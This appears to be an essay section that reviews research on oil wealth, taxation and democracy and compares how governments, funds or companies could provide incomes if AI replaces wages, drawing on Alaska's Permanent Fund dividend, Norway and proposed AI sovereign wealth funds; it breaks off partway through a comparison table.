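Studies that compare countries with and without oil can mislead because the countries also differ in other ways. Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, object that such studies assume Venezuela could have developed like Denmark if it had never found oil. They think Colombia is a fairer comparison because the two countries separated only in 1830 and both were poor and authoritarian when Venezuela discovered oil in 1917.

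Haber and Menaldo therefore asked whether countries became less democratic as their own oil income grew. One of their methods, country fixed effects, subtracts each country's long-run average from its figures for each year, which removes the effect of anything permanent about the country, such as its geography. But a country that has always had oil and always been a dictatorship then contributes almost nothing to the result, even though it may be the kind of case the theory is about.

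They found no resource curse. The version they published in 2011 covered 1800 to 2006. When they individually examined 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, greater resource income was associated with less democracy in only eight.

Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalyzed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* and objected to this country-by-country approach. Suppose oil states rise from 30 to 40 on a 100-point democracy scale while other states rise from 40 to 65. Oil would look harmless in a study of only the oil states because they became more democratic, even though they gained 15 points less than the others. Haber and Menaldo compared oil states with their neighbors in other tests, so this objection applies to only part of their work.

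### Why the choice of period matters

Andersen and Ross's second objection was to combining two centuries of data. Only a few countries produced much oil before the 1940s, and until the late 1960s a handful of Western companies kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. In the 1970s governments nationalized the companies' property or forced the companies to accept new contracts. According to one estimate that Andersen and Ross cite, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. If oil keeps dictators in power by paying for their governments, it should have had a much weaker effect before the 1970s.

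The table shows how likely a dictatorship was to become a democracy in any one year. Andersen and Ross count a country as an oil producer if its oil income was more than $100 per person.

| Period | Without oil | With oil |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–2002 | 1.23% | 1.58% |
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% |

Over the whole period, oil appears to make no difference to whether a dictatorship becomes democratic. But at the rates for 1981–2002, a dictatorship without oil had about a 56% chance of becoming democratic during those 22 years, compared with about 29% for one with oil.

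Andersen and Ross also found that oil held back democracy after about 1980 when they used fixed effects, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the year they choose for the change. In one version of their model, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if they dated the change to 1980, and by 4.7 points if they dated it to 1984. Governments took control of their oil in different years, so no single date is correct, and the true effect could be fairly small.

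### Missing and inaccurate data

Dictatorships publish less data than democracies, and most researchers leave out any year in which a country's figures are incomplete. In *The Missing Dimension of the Political Resource Curse Debate*, Lall argues that this leaves too many democracies in the sample. He estimated the missing figures from the rest of the data and reran seven studies, including Haber and Menaldo's. The results converged on a resource curse that began only after the nationalizations of the 1970s.

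*Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Anar Ahmadov, 2014) combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found that, overall, more oil was associated with less democracy, though the strength of the link varied between regions and with countries' institutions. However, Lall notes that 27 of the 29 studies handled missing data mainly by leaving out incomplete observations. Combining the studies cannot correct this flaw.

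Errors in the data cause a different problem. Rosenberg (2026), in *Reliable Panel Regression*, explains why fixed effects can make a real effect look smaller than it is. Oil income and democracy change slowly, so most of the real differences are between countries. Fixed effects remove those differences and leave small yearly movements, many of which may be mistakes in the records. Under standard assumptions about such mistakes, the share of the true effect that remains is

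(*r* − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

where *r* is the share of the variation in the recorded figures that is real, and *b* is the share of the variation that lies between countries. If 90% of the variation is real and 75% lies between countries, fixed effects recover only 60% of the true effect. This is a good reason not to treat a fixed-effects result of zero as proof that oil does nothing. But when Rosenberg reran Haber and Menaldo's analysis, measurement error alone could not explain why they found no effect. Their choice of period is a more convincing explanation.

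Bad government also tends to reduce oil production because, as Ross notes, companies invest less in badly governed countries. Traviss Cassidy's *The Long-Run Effects of Oil Wealth on Development* (2019) accounts for this by using petroleum geology, which no government chooses. It finds that oil production impedes democracy, and that studies can greatly understate the harm if they ignore that better-governed countries produce more oil.

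Some researchers still doubt that there is a worldwide resource curse. They argue that the pattern comes from particular historical events in the Middle East and North Africa, and that others have mistaken it for a general one. Most oil-rich countries without a transition to democracy are in that region, though Ross's list also includes Russia, Angola and Gabon. In *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, Schmoll and Swenson report that scholars still disagree about whether the curse exists, but that there is substantial evidence that large oil wealth stabilizes authoritarian rule.

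### When the oil runs down

If oil protects dictators, they should lose some of that protection as production falls. Andersen, Hamang and Ross examined 36 countries whose oil production per person peaked and then declined for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of the 36 were more democratic. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by about 9 points out of 100 relative to the general trend among these oil producers. The increase was about 13 points in countries whose production peaked after 1980.

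The sequence of events fits the rentier mechanism. Government revenue began to fall a year after the peak and was down by about 10% of GDP after ten years. Pro-democracy protests became more common and elections more competitive, but government violence did not decline until later. Other events could have coincided with the peaks, though Andersen and colleagues think this is unlikely. The countries remained much less democratic than countries without oil. Governments seem to answer to people more when they need new sources of money, which is encouraging, but AI income would not run out as an oil field does.

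### Norway and Alaska

Most of this research is about why dictatorships last. The countries with the most advanced AI companies include long-established democracies, so the effect of resource income on existing democracies also matters.

When Norway began producing oil in 1971, women and men had been voting on equal terms since 1913. *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse* (Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu, 2026) quotes the political scientist Terry Lynn Karl, who credits Norway's existing institutions with controlling the scramble for oil money. Karl adds that the country was already rich enough not to need a new kind of revenue. But Norway's government has continued to need its citizens' labor and taxes. Most adults work and pay income tax, along with a 25% tax on most purchases, and the state saves much of the oil money in a fund. Norway shows that democracy can survive a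 large resource income while citizens still work and pay taxes.

Alaska is a closer comparison on taxes. It had an elected state government before oil began to flow from its North Slope in 1977. The state abolished its personal income tax in 1980, has no statewide sales tax, and for decades got most of its general revenue from oil. Voters still rejected sitting governors in 2006 and 2014. But in 2007 two executives of VECO, an oil-services company, admitted bribing state legislators during a dispute over the state's oil tax. The legislature raised the tax later that year.

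Federal investigators built the bribery case, and they worked for a government that did tax Alaskans' wages. If a national government that relied on income from AI companies became corrupt, there might be no higher authority to investigate it.

Studies of larger groups of democracies disagree about how oil affects their stability. According to Ross, some find that it makes democracies more stable, some find no effect, and a few find that it helps rich democracies and harms poor ones. Lall's reanalysis suggests that oil and other nontax revenue have destabilized democracies since 1980. Individual countries provide examples for either view. Timor-Leste became a lasting democracy despite being poor and extremely dependent on oil. Guyana, where ExxonMobil discovered oil in 2015, has become less democratic during its boom, but Swenson and Schmoll, in *Ballots over Barrels*, blame older political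 tensions.

Even where elections continue, resource money can make politicians harder to remove. Brazil divides offshore oil royalties among municipalities using a formula based on location, population, oil production and oil prices, so mayors cannot influence how much their municipalities receive. Bhavnani and colleagues studied about 950 municipalities and found that the money raised incumbents' chances of re-election, especially in places with weak institutions. There, incumbents hired more public employees and spent more on administration and on their campaigns. Turnout also rose, which is another reason not to treat high turnout as proof that voters are in control.

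Resource income therefore seems to keep dictators in power more reliably than it destroys democracies. In an established democracy, it is more likely to entrench politicians and increase corruption than to end elections.

### What people do when a government starts taxing them

Experiments can show whether taxes make people demand more from a government, which is hard to learn from country statistics. Ross describes an experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia in which taxation led people to monitor officials more closely, while a windfall did not.

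Weigel, in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020), studied a real tax in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo. In 2016 the provincial government launched its first citywide campaign to collect property tax and randomly chose which of 356 neighborhoods to include. Collectors went door to door in the chosen neighborhoods, wrote a tax number on each house and asked the owner to pay on the spot. In the other neighborhoods, owners were supposed to go to the tax ministry to pay. The campaign raised the share of owners who paid from 0.1% to 11.6%.

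Weigel then gave residents two ways to make demands on the government. They could attend a town hall meeting with officials or take an anonymous evaluation of the government to a box downtown. People who took part spent about a day's household income on average, counting transport and lost time. In neighborhoods without the campaign, 16% of people did at least one of the two. The campaign raised participation by 5 percentage points, or nearly a third, and the effect showed no sign of fading.

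People who paid the tax were no more likely to participate than those who did not. Participation was higher among people whom collectors had registered but who had not paid. At the town halls, most speakers demanded better services or more say in government in return for paying in future. One complained that the government was doing nothing about erosion and asked, "so why should we pay?" These residents could refuse something the government wanted, which is the kind of leverage citizens might lose to AI.

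Bargaining may not explain the whole effect. The campaign also convinced people that the province was better at raising money than they had thought, so they may have decided it was worth trying to influence. Weigel measured people's demands, not whether the government met them. Ending a tax may also have a different effect from starting one, since former taxpayers in an established democracy would already be used to making demands.

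*Delegating Tax Collection Does Not Adversely Affect Demand for Accountability* (Ahrenshop, Bergeron and colleagues, 2023) reports a later experiment in Kananga on whether residents' demand for accountability depends on who collects the tax. In 2018 the province used its own agents in some neighborhoods and city chiefs, local notables outside the formal state, in others. In the study, 2,631 households in 101 neighborhoods could request a public audit of an antipoverty program. About 17% requested an audit of the government, with no clear difference between the two kinds of neighborhood. Residents generally knew that the province received the money either way, which may be why the choice of collector made no clear difference. The experiment did not compare taxed people with untaxed people, so it does not test Weigel's main result.

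### Taxes that people do not notice

Korinek and Lockwood expect governments to rely more on consumption taxes as wages shrink. Shops often include consumption taxes, such as value added tax (VAT), in their prices, so people may notice them less than taxes on their pay.

De la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues (2020) tested whether this affects how people treat their leaders in *Do Indirect Taxes Bite?*, using 72 sessions of a game in Kampala, Uganda. Volunteers playing citizens earned money by doing a task and used some of it to buy a household item such as soap. Depending on the version, they paid a direct tax, a VAT or no tax. A volunteer playing the leader then received 1,000 shillings to keep or share. Citizens could spend 100 shillings to fine the leader 400 for sharing too little.

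Citizens demanded about 27 shillings more from the leader when the researchers made the VAT obvious than when the researchers mentioned it only once. An equally obvious direct tax had about the same effect. Even with the less obvious VAT, citizens demanded more than when the leader's money was a windfall. The 27-shilling difference is small, but it suggests that people demand more when they notice what they are paying.

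The same researchers compared taxes and corruption in 195 countries from 1980 to 2018. They ran 3,003 versions of the analysis to check whether the result depended on which other factors they included. Higher direct taxes went with less corruption in every version, and the link was statistically significant in 93% of them. Indirect taxes, such as VAT, were significantly linked to lower corruption in only 11%. Even for direct taxes the link was modest, with an increase equal to 5% of GDP going with about 2.4% less corruption.

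A government could make a consumption tax more noticeable by printing the amount on every receipt, but that might not be enough if people lived on a basic income. The players in Kampala had earned the money they paid in tax, so they had reason to feel that the leader was spending their money. People who pay tax out of a government payment may not feel this way, and the experiment did not test whether they do. But people can keep their political rights without paying direct taxes. De la Cuesta and colleagues cite estimates that about 44% of Americans pay no income tax, and these people can still vote.

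### Workers who could stop the economy

The evidence on labor is more historical. In *Capitalist Development and Democracy* (1992), Dietrich Rueschemeyer, Evelyne Huber Stephens and John Stephens compared the histories of countries in Europe, Latin America and the Caribbean. They concluded that industrial workers were the most consistent supporters of democracy and large landowners its most consistent opponents, while the middle classes could support either side. They argued that industry helped democracy by bringing workers together where they could organize and by weakening the landowners.

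Adaner Usmani tested a similar idea in *Democracy and the Class Struggle* (2018), using data from many countries over more than a century. Usmani measured workers' ability to disrupt the economy by how many people worked in industries such as manufacturing, mining and transport. Countries with more workers in these industries and weaker landlords tended to be more democratic. Usmani attributes a substantial part of the gap in democracy between rich and poor countries to these differences.

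*Who Revolts?* (2019), by Sirianne Dahlum, Carl Henrik Knutsen and Tore Wig, records which social groups dominated mass opposition movements between 1900 and 2006. Democracy was more likely to follow movements led by industrial workers or the urban middle classes than other movements, and the evidence was stronger for workers.

People who cannot vote can still gain political influence when the economy needs their labor, as Black South Africans did under apartheid. They could not vote in national elections until 1994, but mines and factories relied on their work. As strikes and unrest spread in 1985, executives of some of the country's largest companies traveled to Zambia to meet leaders of the banned African National Congress. Labor was only one of several pressures on the government, which also faced international sanctions and the end of the Cold War.

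Rulers can also respond to their need for labor with force, so being needed gives people leverage only if they can organize and refuse to work without being violently suppressed. After plague killed much of Europe's population in the fourteenth century, landlords everywhere were short of workers. Western European peasants gradually gained more freedom, but Eastern European landlords later tied peasants more tightly to the land. Slaveholders in the American South also used force to control the people whose labor they depended on completely.

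Workers have not always led the fight for democracy. In *Paths toward Democracy* (1999), Ruth Berins Collier found that elites often extended the vote for their own reasons in earlier transitions, and that many accounts had understated workers' part in later ones.

These studies cannot easily separate workers' power to disrupt production from their power to organize, because large workplaces gave them both. If workers' influence came mostly from disruption, people without jobs would lose much of it, but if organization mattered more, tenants' groups, churches or associations of benefit recipients might replace some of what was lost.

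The decline of American unions is a partial test of this question. About a third of workers belonged to unions in the mid-1950s, compared with about a tenth today. Elections continued over that period, but the top federal income tax rate fell from 91% to 37%. The tax cuts are consistent with politicians having less reason to listen to workers, though there are many other explanations. The comparison is also limited because most people who left or never joined a union still had jobs.

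### How far AI resembles oil

Some small Gulf states come close to needing neither their citizens' taxes nor their labor. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, citizens are a small minority, and foreigners do most of the work in private companies. Citizens receive free schooling and health care, and many have well-paid government jobs. These benefits are evidence against the prediction in *The Intelligence Curse* that governments would stop investing in people who bring in no revenue. But these citizens have very little power over their rulers. Kuwaitis have had more, through a parliament elected since 1963 that could question ministers. In May 2024 the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years.

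The ruling families of these countries were in power before the oil money came, so their history is weak evidence of how a democracy would change. It does show that a government can support people generously for decades without giving them much say.

AI income also differs from oil income in who receives it first. In the research on oil, the effect appears mainly after governments took the profits from private companies. Profits from AI go to companies, so a government would still depend on the few businesses that paid its taxes. If it took over the AI industry to fund a basic income, it would depend less on those businesses but become more like an oil state.

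AI companies can also move more easily than oil fields. In 1985, Robert Bates and Da-Hsiang Donald Lien argued that rulers have most reason to share power with taxpayers who can move their wealth out of reach. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies might therefore consult its taxpayers carefully, but those taxpayers would be companies rather than citizens. An AI company that disliked an inspection law could threaten to book its profits or build its next data center elsewhere.

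A new data center needs land, electricity and permission to build. A town can refuse a site even if none of its residents has a job, which gives them some leverage that citizens of oil states may lack. But the company can approach another town, and the town has much less leverage once the data center is built. AI companies also depend on advanced chips from a small number of suppliers. Governments that control the chip trade therefore have leverage over these companies, but citizens can use it only if they control those governments.

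Established democracies have courts, parties and a free press that most oil dictatorships lacked, so Norway is probably a better guide to their future than Saudi Arabia. But Norway's example doesn't show what would happen if a democracy stopped needing its citizens' work as well as one source of revenue. Norway also had the advantage of acting early, since its parliament agreed on principles for national control of oil in 1971, before the industry had become the country's largest source of wealth.

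## State payments, company payments or shares: which leaves citizens most independent?

Norway decided early who would own its oil. A country that expected AI to replace most wages would also have to decide how people without wages would get an income. It could tax AI companies and pay benefits or a basic income, own shares in the companies and pay a dividend, let the companies pay people directly, or give each person capital to keep. AI companies, politicians and researchers proposed versions of all of these in 2025 and 2026.

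### Benefits and a basic income paid from taxes

The cheapest option is to pay only the people who need money. Anthropic (2026), which makes the AI model Claude, takes this approach in its economic policy framework for a severe recession. If unemployment reached about 10%, monthly payments would go to displaced workers who had used up their unemployment insurance, and to new job seekers who could not find work after "some period of documented search". People who took jobs in short-staffed fields such as elder care would receive more. An official would have to judge whether each search was good enough, and American parents on welfare voted less in states where caseworkers enforced strict rules of this kind.

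If unemployment rose beyond any past peak, Anthropic would let more people qualify for benefits and move payments toward a common amount, regardless of past earnings. This would be closer to a basic income, which Anthropic lists as a possibility without endorsing it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026). He said a basic income could become necessary if AI permanently reduced the demand for labor, and that taxes on AI companies or capital gains could pay for it.

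A basic income would give officials little chance to single out a critic, but it would depend on the legislature finding the money every year. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) estimate that paying every American $15,000 a year, slightly less than the poverty line for a single person, would cost more than $5 trillion. That nearly equals all current federal spending apart from defense and interest. Legislators who wanted to save money would look to the payment first, and a narrow majority could cut it.

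Public support for a basic income is also uncertain. Dynan and colleagues cite a survey that asked 12,000 Americans to imagine that robots and AI did almost all paid work. As a way to ensure people still had an income, 39% preferred a guaranteed public job and 31% a universal payment. A guaranteed job would again put people under a boss, one employed by the government.

### Taxing AI while governments still have a reason to

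A token tax is one way to raise the money. Under the plan in *Position*, an AI company would owe the government a percentage of what it billed customers for tokens, so a 10% rate would mean 10 cents on each dollar. The cloud company whose computers ran the model would check the token count, because the AI company could understate it. If the check failed, the cloud company would apply a rate based on average use, and as a last resort it would examine the model from the inside. Governments would collect the tax where people used the AI, so Kenya could tax its residents' use of an American model. That would help countries that have trouble taxing American companies' profits.

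The token tax would apply only to final consumers, to avoid discouraging investment. A chatbot that one business sold to another would be exempt, so if most AI use were inside companies, most tokens would go untaxed. People living on a basic income would pay part of the remaining tax out of that income.

*Position* argues for passing the tax before governments lose the incentive to do so. As evidence, it cites oil states, claiming that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi and Omani citizens, who are fairly well off but have little political power.

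The advice to act early is sound even without that comparison. Dynan and colleagues warn that if the gains from AI go mostly to rich owners of capital, those owners may gain enough influence to block some policies while governments wait for better evidence. They suggest starting with small programs or passing laws with automatic triggers. For example, a law could have the government start buying shares once capital's portion of national income passes a set level. A later legislature could still repeal the trigger, so an early law also needs people who will defend it.

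### How Alaska's dividend began

Alaska's dividend was an attempt to create such defenders. The state earned $900 million from selling drilling rights at Prudhoe Bay in 1969 and spent it within a few years, so many residents doubted that politicians would save any future oil money. In 1976 about two-thirds of voters approved a constitutional amendment that created the Permanent Fund. According to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Alaska’s Largest Renewable Financial Resource*, at least 25% of the state's mineral royalties must go into the fund. The state can invest this principal but can't spend it. The amendment left the legislature in control of the fund's earnings.

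Governor Jay Hammond wanted residents to receive some of those earnings. He reasoned that if every Alaskan had a stake in the fund, no politician could dismantle it without losing votes, according to a 2019 article by Robyn Sundlee on Brown University's website. The first version of the dividend would have paid long-term residents more, but the US Supreme Court struck it down in 1982 because it discriminated against newcomers. Everyone then received the same $1,000. From 1983, a formula in state law set the amount. It gave residents about half of the fund's average income over five years, according to McCabe's *How does the PFD belong to you?*.

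Hammond's plan worked for more than 30 years. When the state asked voters in 1999 whether it could use some of the fund's earnings to balance the budget, 83% said no.

### The cut of 2016 and the governor's race of 2018

Oil prices collapsed in 2014 and 2015, leaving Alaska, which has no income tax or statewide sales tax, with a large budget deficit. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed half the money for the dividend, which reduced each payment from $2,052 to $1,022.

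One sitting state senator and two former ones sued, arguing that the law required the state to transfer the dividend money automatically. Alaska's supreme court ruled against them in 2017, finding that the legislature had to approve the dividend every year and that the governor could veto it (Alaska Watchman, 2026, an opinion piece that favors larger dividends). That year's payment was $1,100, though the formula would have produced more than $2,300, according to Alaska Public Media's *PFD announcement fanfare is gone as dividends are cut in half* (2017). The formula is still in state law, but legislators don't have to follow it.

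A 2018 law then allowed the state to draw a fixed percentage of the fund's value each year for public services as well as dividends, and schools and dividends have competed for the same money since.

In that year's race for governor, the Republican Mike Dunleavy promised residents up to $6,700 each, partly to make up for the earlier cuts. Walker, who was running for re-election, dropped out shortly before the vote, and Dunleavy beat the Democratic candidate by about seven points. To help pay for the dividend, Dunleavy vetoed $444 million of other spending in 2019, then reversed some of the vetoes when opponents began a campaign to remove him from office. By Sundlee's account, the remaining cuts took $130 million from Medicaid, $70 million from the state university and 31% from the ferry system, and ended state funding for public broadcasting. The legislature set the dividend at about $1,600,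 so Alaskans lost services without getting the payment Dunleavy had promised.

Alaska's dividend reached $3,284 in 2022, when Governor Dunleavy won re-election, and fell to $1,000 in 2025. Since 2020 legislators have approved larger dividends in election years than in others, according to the Juneau Empire. The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026) gives the latest figure as $1,200, including $200 for energy costs. Prices have more than tripled since the first dividend in 1982, so the latest one buys about a third as much.

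### How secure the dividend turned out to be

Alaska's politicians reduced everyone's dividend equally, and there is no sign that they used it to punish their critics. This is what supporters of universal payments would predict. But equal treatment did not protect residents as a group when the state ran short of money.

Hammond was right that reducing the dividend would be unpopular, but anger at the cut did not bring back the old formula. Restoring it would have required new taxes or deeper cuts to services. In 2026 Cathy Giessel, a leader of the state senate, said that $1,000 "isn't enough" but was all Alaska could afford (KMXT, 2026). Legislators had already rejected Dunleavy's plan to combine large dividends with a sales tax and a stricter spending limit. Economists compare dividend cuts to a regressive tax, because losing $1,000 takes a far larger share of a $20,000 income than of a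 $200,000 income.

The dividend may not stay universal either. According to Must Read Alaska, a conservative news site, a 2025 bill would have fixed it at $1,000 and ended it for anyone earning more than $50,000, but was unlikely to pass that year. If a similar bill passed, poorer residents would have fewer allies the next time legislators wanted to reduce the payment.

Dynan and colleagues argue that public ownership of companies would be harder to reverse than a tax, because a narrow majority can change a tax rate, while selling the public's shares would face greater legal and political obstacles. Alaska's experience only partly supports this. Its fund has grown to $83 billion and the principal is still protected, but a single veto halved the payments to residents. A national fund would therefore need separate protection for its payments.

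### Whether the dividend crowds out other public business

Sundlee argues that Alaska's dividend let Dunleavy turn the 2018 election into a vote on the size of the check, and that a basic income could "overwhelm all other governmental concerns". One election is weak evidence, and Sundlee had managed a Democratic legislator's campaign that year. Alaska also paid for both dividends and public services for three decades, as long as oil revenue could cover them.

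Since 2016, Alaska's legislators have more often cut the dividend to protect services than the other way around. The fund now pays for more than half of state operations in a typical year. In April 2026 the state House approved a $1,500 dividend and more money for education, according to KMXT's *Alaska House passes budget with $1,500 Permanent Fund dividend* (2026), but residents eventually received less than $1,500.

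Alaska's dividend seems to take up political attention more than money. A 2024 Juneau Empire article calls its size a dominant issue in every legislative session since 2016. In 2024 the governor wanted more than $3,000, the house majority wanted about $2,270, and the final amount was $1,702. A legislature that spends months on this has less time for other matters, such as how state agencies use AI. The dividend is also only a small part of Alaskans' income. Voters who lived entirely on one would have much more reason to choose candidates by the size of the dividend they promised.

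### A national fund that owns AI companies

In February 2025, President Trump ordered the creation of a US sovereign wealth fund, which is a government-owned investment fund. About 20 American states already have one, but The Fulcrum reports that nearly all of them use the money only for public education.

Several people have since proposed a fund that would own shares in AI companies. In April 2026, OpenAI called for a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI's growth, in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), which describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". In July its chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed that the company give 5% of its equity to a national fund, according to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Proposes 5% Equity Stake* (2026). At the $850 billion valuation in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan,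 2026), that stake would be worth a one-time sum of about $125 for each American.

A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026 would take a far larger share, through a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the biggest AI companies, paid in shares. According to Fortune (2026), it would cover AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. His Senate office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5% dividend would pay everyone a little over $1,000 a year. Paying everyone $15,000 a year at the same rate would take a fund of about $100 trillion.

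A commission of seven would run the fund and use its voting shares to block decisions that hurt the public. The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Citizens would receive an income and gain some control over AI companies, but they would exercise that control only through these seven people. In 1989, the British economist James Meade suggested that the state own about half of the country's capital, use the income to pay everyone a social dividend, and leave others to manage the companies. Meade's plan would give a government less power to abuse, but it would also give citizens less control over AI.

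Any government that relies on AI shares will lose money if it restricts AI. If an inspection law reduced the dividend by 10%, each American would lose about $100 a year under Sanders's fund, or $1,500 if the dividend were $15,000. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that AI companies may want the state as a shareholder partly to protect themselves against regulation. The fund could reduce this conflict by owning shares in many kinds of companies. Norway's fund invests only abroad and normally holds no more than 10% of a company's voting shares.

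Owning many kinds of companies would also protect the dividend if AI shares fell. Sanders's office says the companies, not the government, would bear the losses. But the public's shares would lose value too, and dividends would probably shrink just when AI companies were in trouble.

Some of Trump's allies oppose public ownership altogether. *美国版“AI全民红利”？*, an article by 鲍 on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports that the former White House AI adviser David Sacks warned that public ownership could lead to a surveillance system that scores citizens' behavior. It also describes a South Korean official's proposal for a "citizen dividend" from the extra profits that AI brings. South Korea could pay that dividend from taxes without owning shares. This would avoid much of the danger Sacks describes, but a later government could cancel the dividend more easily.

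### Payments and free services from AI companies

AI companies could also pay people directly. In October 2026 Anthropic said it would commit 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, if its stockholders approved. ABC News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (2026) reports that the fund might support non-profits or give money to "specific populations", but will not pay for lobbying or political campaigns. At a company valuation of nearly $1 trillion, the shares would be worth about $150 for each American.

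The fund is an entity within the company, and Anthropic has not yet explained who will choose the recipients. Recipients could not sue if the payments stopped unless the fund's rules gave them a legal claim, and they have no vote over who runs it. The company could give up most of its power over the fund by permanently transferring the shares to trustees it could not replace.

A company could provide free AI services, such as tutoring or medical advice, instead of money. These might be valuable, but people cannot pay rent with them, and the company could close a user's account or change its terms.

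Altman's idea of "universal basic compute" would give everyone a share of an AI system's computing power. TechSpot quotes him as saying "they can use it, they can resell it". People could sell their share to pay rent, though the price would fall if millions sold at once. In 2026 Altman said he believed in basic income less than he once had, and that people needed collective ownership of computing power, company shares or something else. Weeks objects in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net* that private schemes risk "replacing democratic citizenship with corporate dependency". That is a fair criticism of computing power that a company gives away and can take back, but it applies less to a legal share in machines that people own together.

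*Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) favors public computing cooperatives, arguing that citizens' ability to take part in politics will increasingly depend on which AI models they can run. A tenants' group with its own computing power could use an AI model to examine the city's housing system, which a cash payment might not allow. But the cooperative would need enough computing power to train models as well as run them, and officials would probably decide how much funding it received.

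### Capital that each person owns

In *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964), Meade imagined an economy in which a few people owned the automated industries and many others worked as their servants. He called it a "Brave New Capitalists' Paradise". One remedy he considered was a property-owning democracy, in which capital stays in private hands but nearly everyone has a substantial amount.

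The philosopher John Rawls adopted the idea of a property-owning democracy in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and later contrasted it with the welfare state, which lets a small class own most productive property and then helps those who end up with too little. His property-owning democracy spreads property, education and training widely from the start, so that a small group cannot control the economy and, through it, politics. If AI made most skills worthless in the labor market, people would have to rely almost entirely on property for their economic independence.

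The US government has taken a small step in this direction by putting $1,000 into an investment account for each child born from 2025 through 2028. Anthropic wants to make these accounts permanent, extend them to adults, and fund them partly with shares in AI companies. Anthropic says the accounts must start before AI causes visible disruption, because they take time to grow. At 5% a year, $1,000 would grow to about $2,400 in 18 years and then earn about $120 a year. At the same rate, an income of $15,000 a year would require $300,000 for each person.

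Researchers call a larger version universal basic capital. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes giving each person a right to part of the economy's capital income. The payments rise as the capital stock grows, so nobody has to choose an index to adjust them. The paper also argues that this could avoid high taxes on capital, which might drive investment abroad. But a government would first have to obtain the capital by taxing its owners, buying it from them or persuading them to give it away.

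It is hard to take shares from a single critic who owns them outright, and if the company stops all dividend payments, she can sell her shares.

### Keeping the shares

The freedom to sell also means people may not keep their shares for long. In 1992, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many quickly sold them for very little, and managers and wealthy investors gained control of much of the country's industry. When Chile let people draw on their pension accounts during the pandemic, they withdrew about $50 billion, and millions emptied their accounts. Many badly needed the money, but spending it left them with less for the next crisis.

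The government could forbid people to sell their shares. When Congress settled Alaska Natives' land claims in 1971, it transferred land and money to new corporations and gave each eligible person 100 shares. It banned sales for 20 years, and later extended the ban unless a corporation's shareholders voted to end it. More than 50 years later, Alaska Natives still own these corporations. But Congress gave no shares to children born after the settlement, and many had to wait to inherit them. A similar scheme for AI shares would need to provide for each new generation.

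A ban on sales also makes the shares less useful to someone whose other income stops. Dynan and colleagues describe possible compromises, such as accounts that people could cash in only after certain life events. Someone would have to decide which events counted. If losing a state payment did not count, people who lost one could draw only the yearly income from their shares.

Wealth can become concentrated again even if nobody sells their shares. Suppose the public and a few rich owners each hold half of a country's capital, and all of it earns 5% a year. The public spends its earnings because it has nothing else to live on, while the owners reinvest all of theirs. After 30 years, the owners' holdings are 4.3 times their original size, and the public's share of the total has fallen from 50% to 19%.

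*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a model of Britain in which foreigners own the AI. If Britain does not tax their AI profits, the foreign owners reinvest the money and eventually own most of Britain's capital. A tax on digital services holds their share to about half, and a tax on profits leaving the country, with the proceeds paid to citizens, holds it to about 40%. Wide ownership would therefore probably need continuing taxes on large fortunes, which a legislature could repeal.

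### Control over companies and protection from the state

Small shareholders also have little say in how companies use AI, so owning shares individually would do more for people's independence than for their control over AI. Some technology companies give their founders shares with extra votes, which is how Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta while owning only a small part of it. Other investors can sometimes win shareholder votes if large funds join them. According to The New Republic, a tiny investment firm won three seats on ExxonMobil's board in 2021 with the support of the three largest US pension funds. But if citizens held their AI shares through investment funds, the fund managers would usually cast the votes.

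Ownership is also secure only as far as the government respects it. In 2010 Hungary's government told about three million people with private pension accounts that they would lose future state pension rights if they kept the accounts. Around 97% moved back to the state system, and the government took over assets worth about $14 billion. It could do this without police because a few funds held all the accounts and people also depended on the government for the rest of their pensions.

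### How the schemes compare

People would probably be most independent if they owned shares outright in many different companies and could sell them, provided they held enough to live on. An equal payment that the constitution protects comes next. People are most exposed when they rely on payments that a company can stop whenever it likes, even if those payments are generous.

A mixture might be safer than any one scheme. Someone who received $1,000 a month from the state, $1,000 from a public fund and $1,000 from her own shares could lose any one of these and keep the other two. This works only if the sources are independent. If AI profits paid for all three, one bad year for the industry could reduce all three payments, and she would have a strong reason to oppose any law that might lower those profits.

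The table describes each scheme as the only source of income.

| Scheme | Who could stop or shrink it | What that would cost them | Conditions, and who judges them | What recipients could fall back on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Means-tested benefit | Officials, for one person; legislators, for everyone | Little for one person, apart from a possible appeal; some votes for a general cut | Need, and often job search; officials judge | Very little, since savings may disqualify them |
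| Basic income from taxes | Legislators | Many votes, unless the alternative is higher taxes or fewer services | Residence or citizenship; few decisions for officials | Savings |
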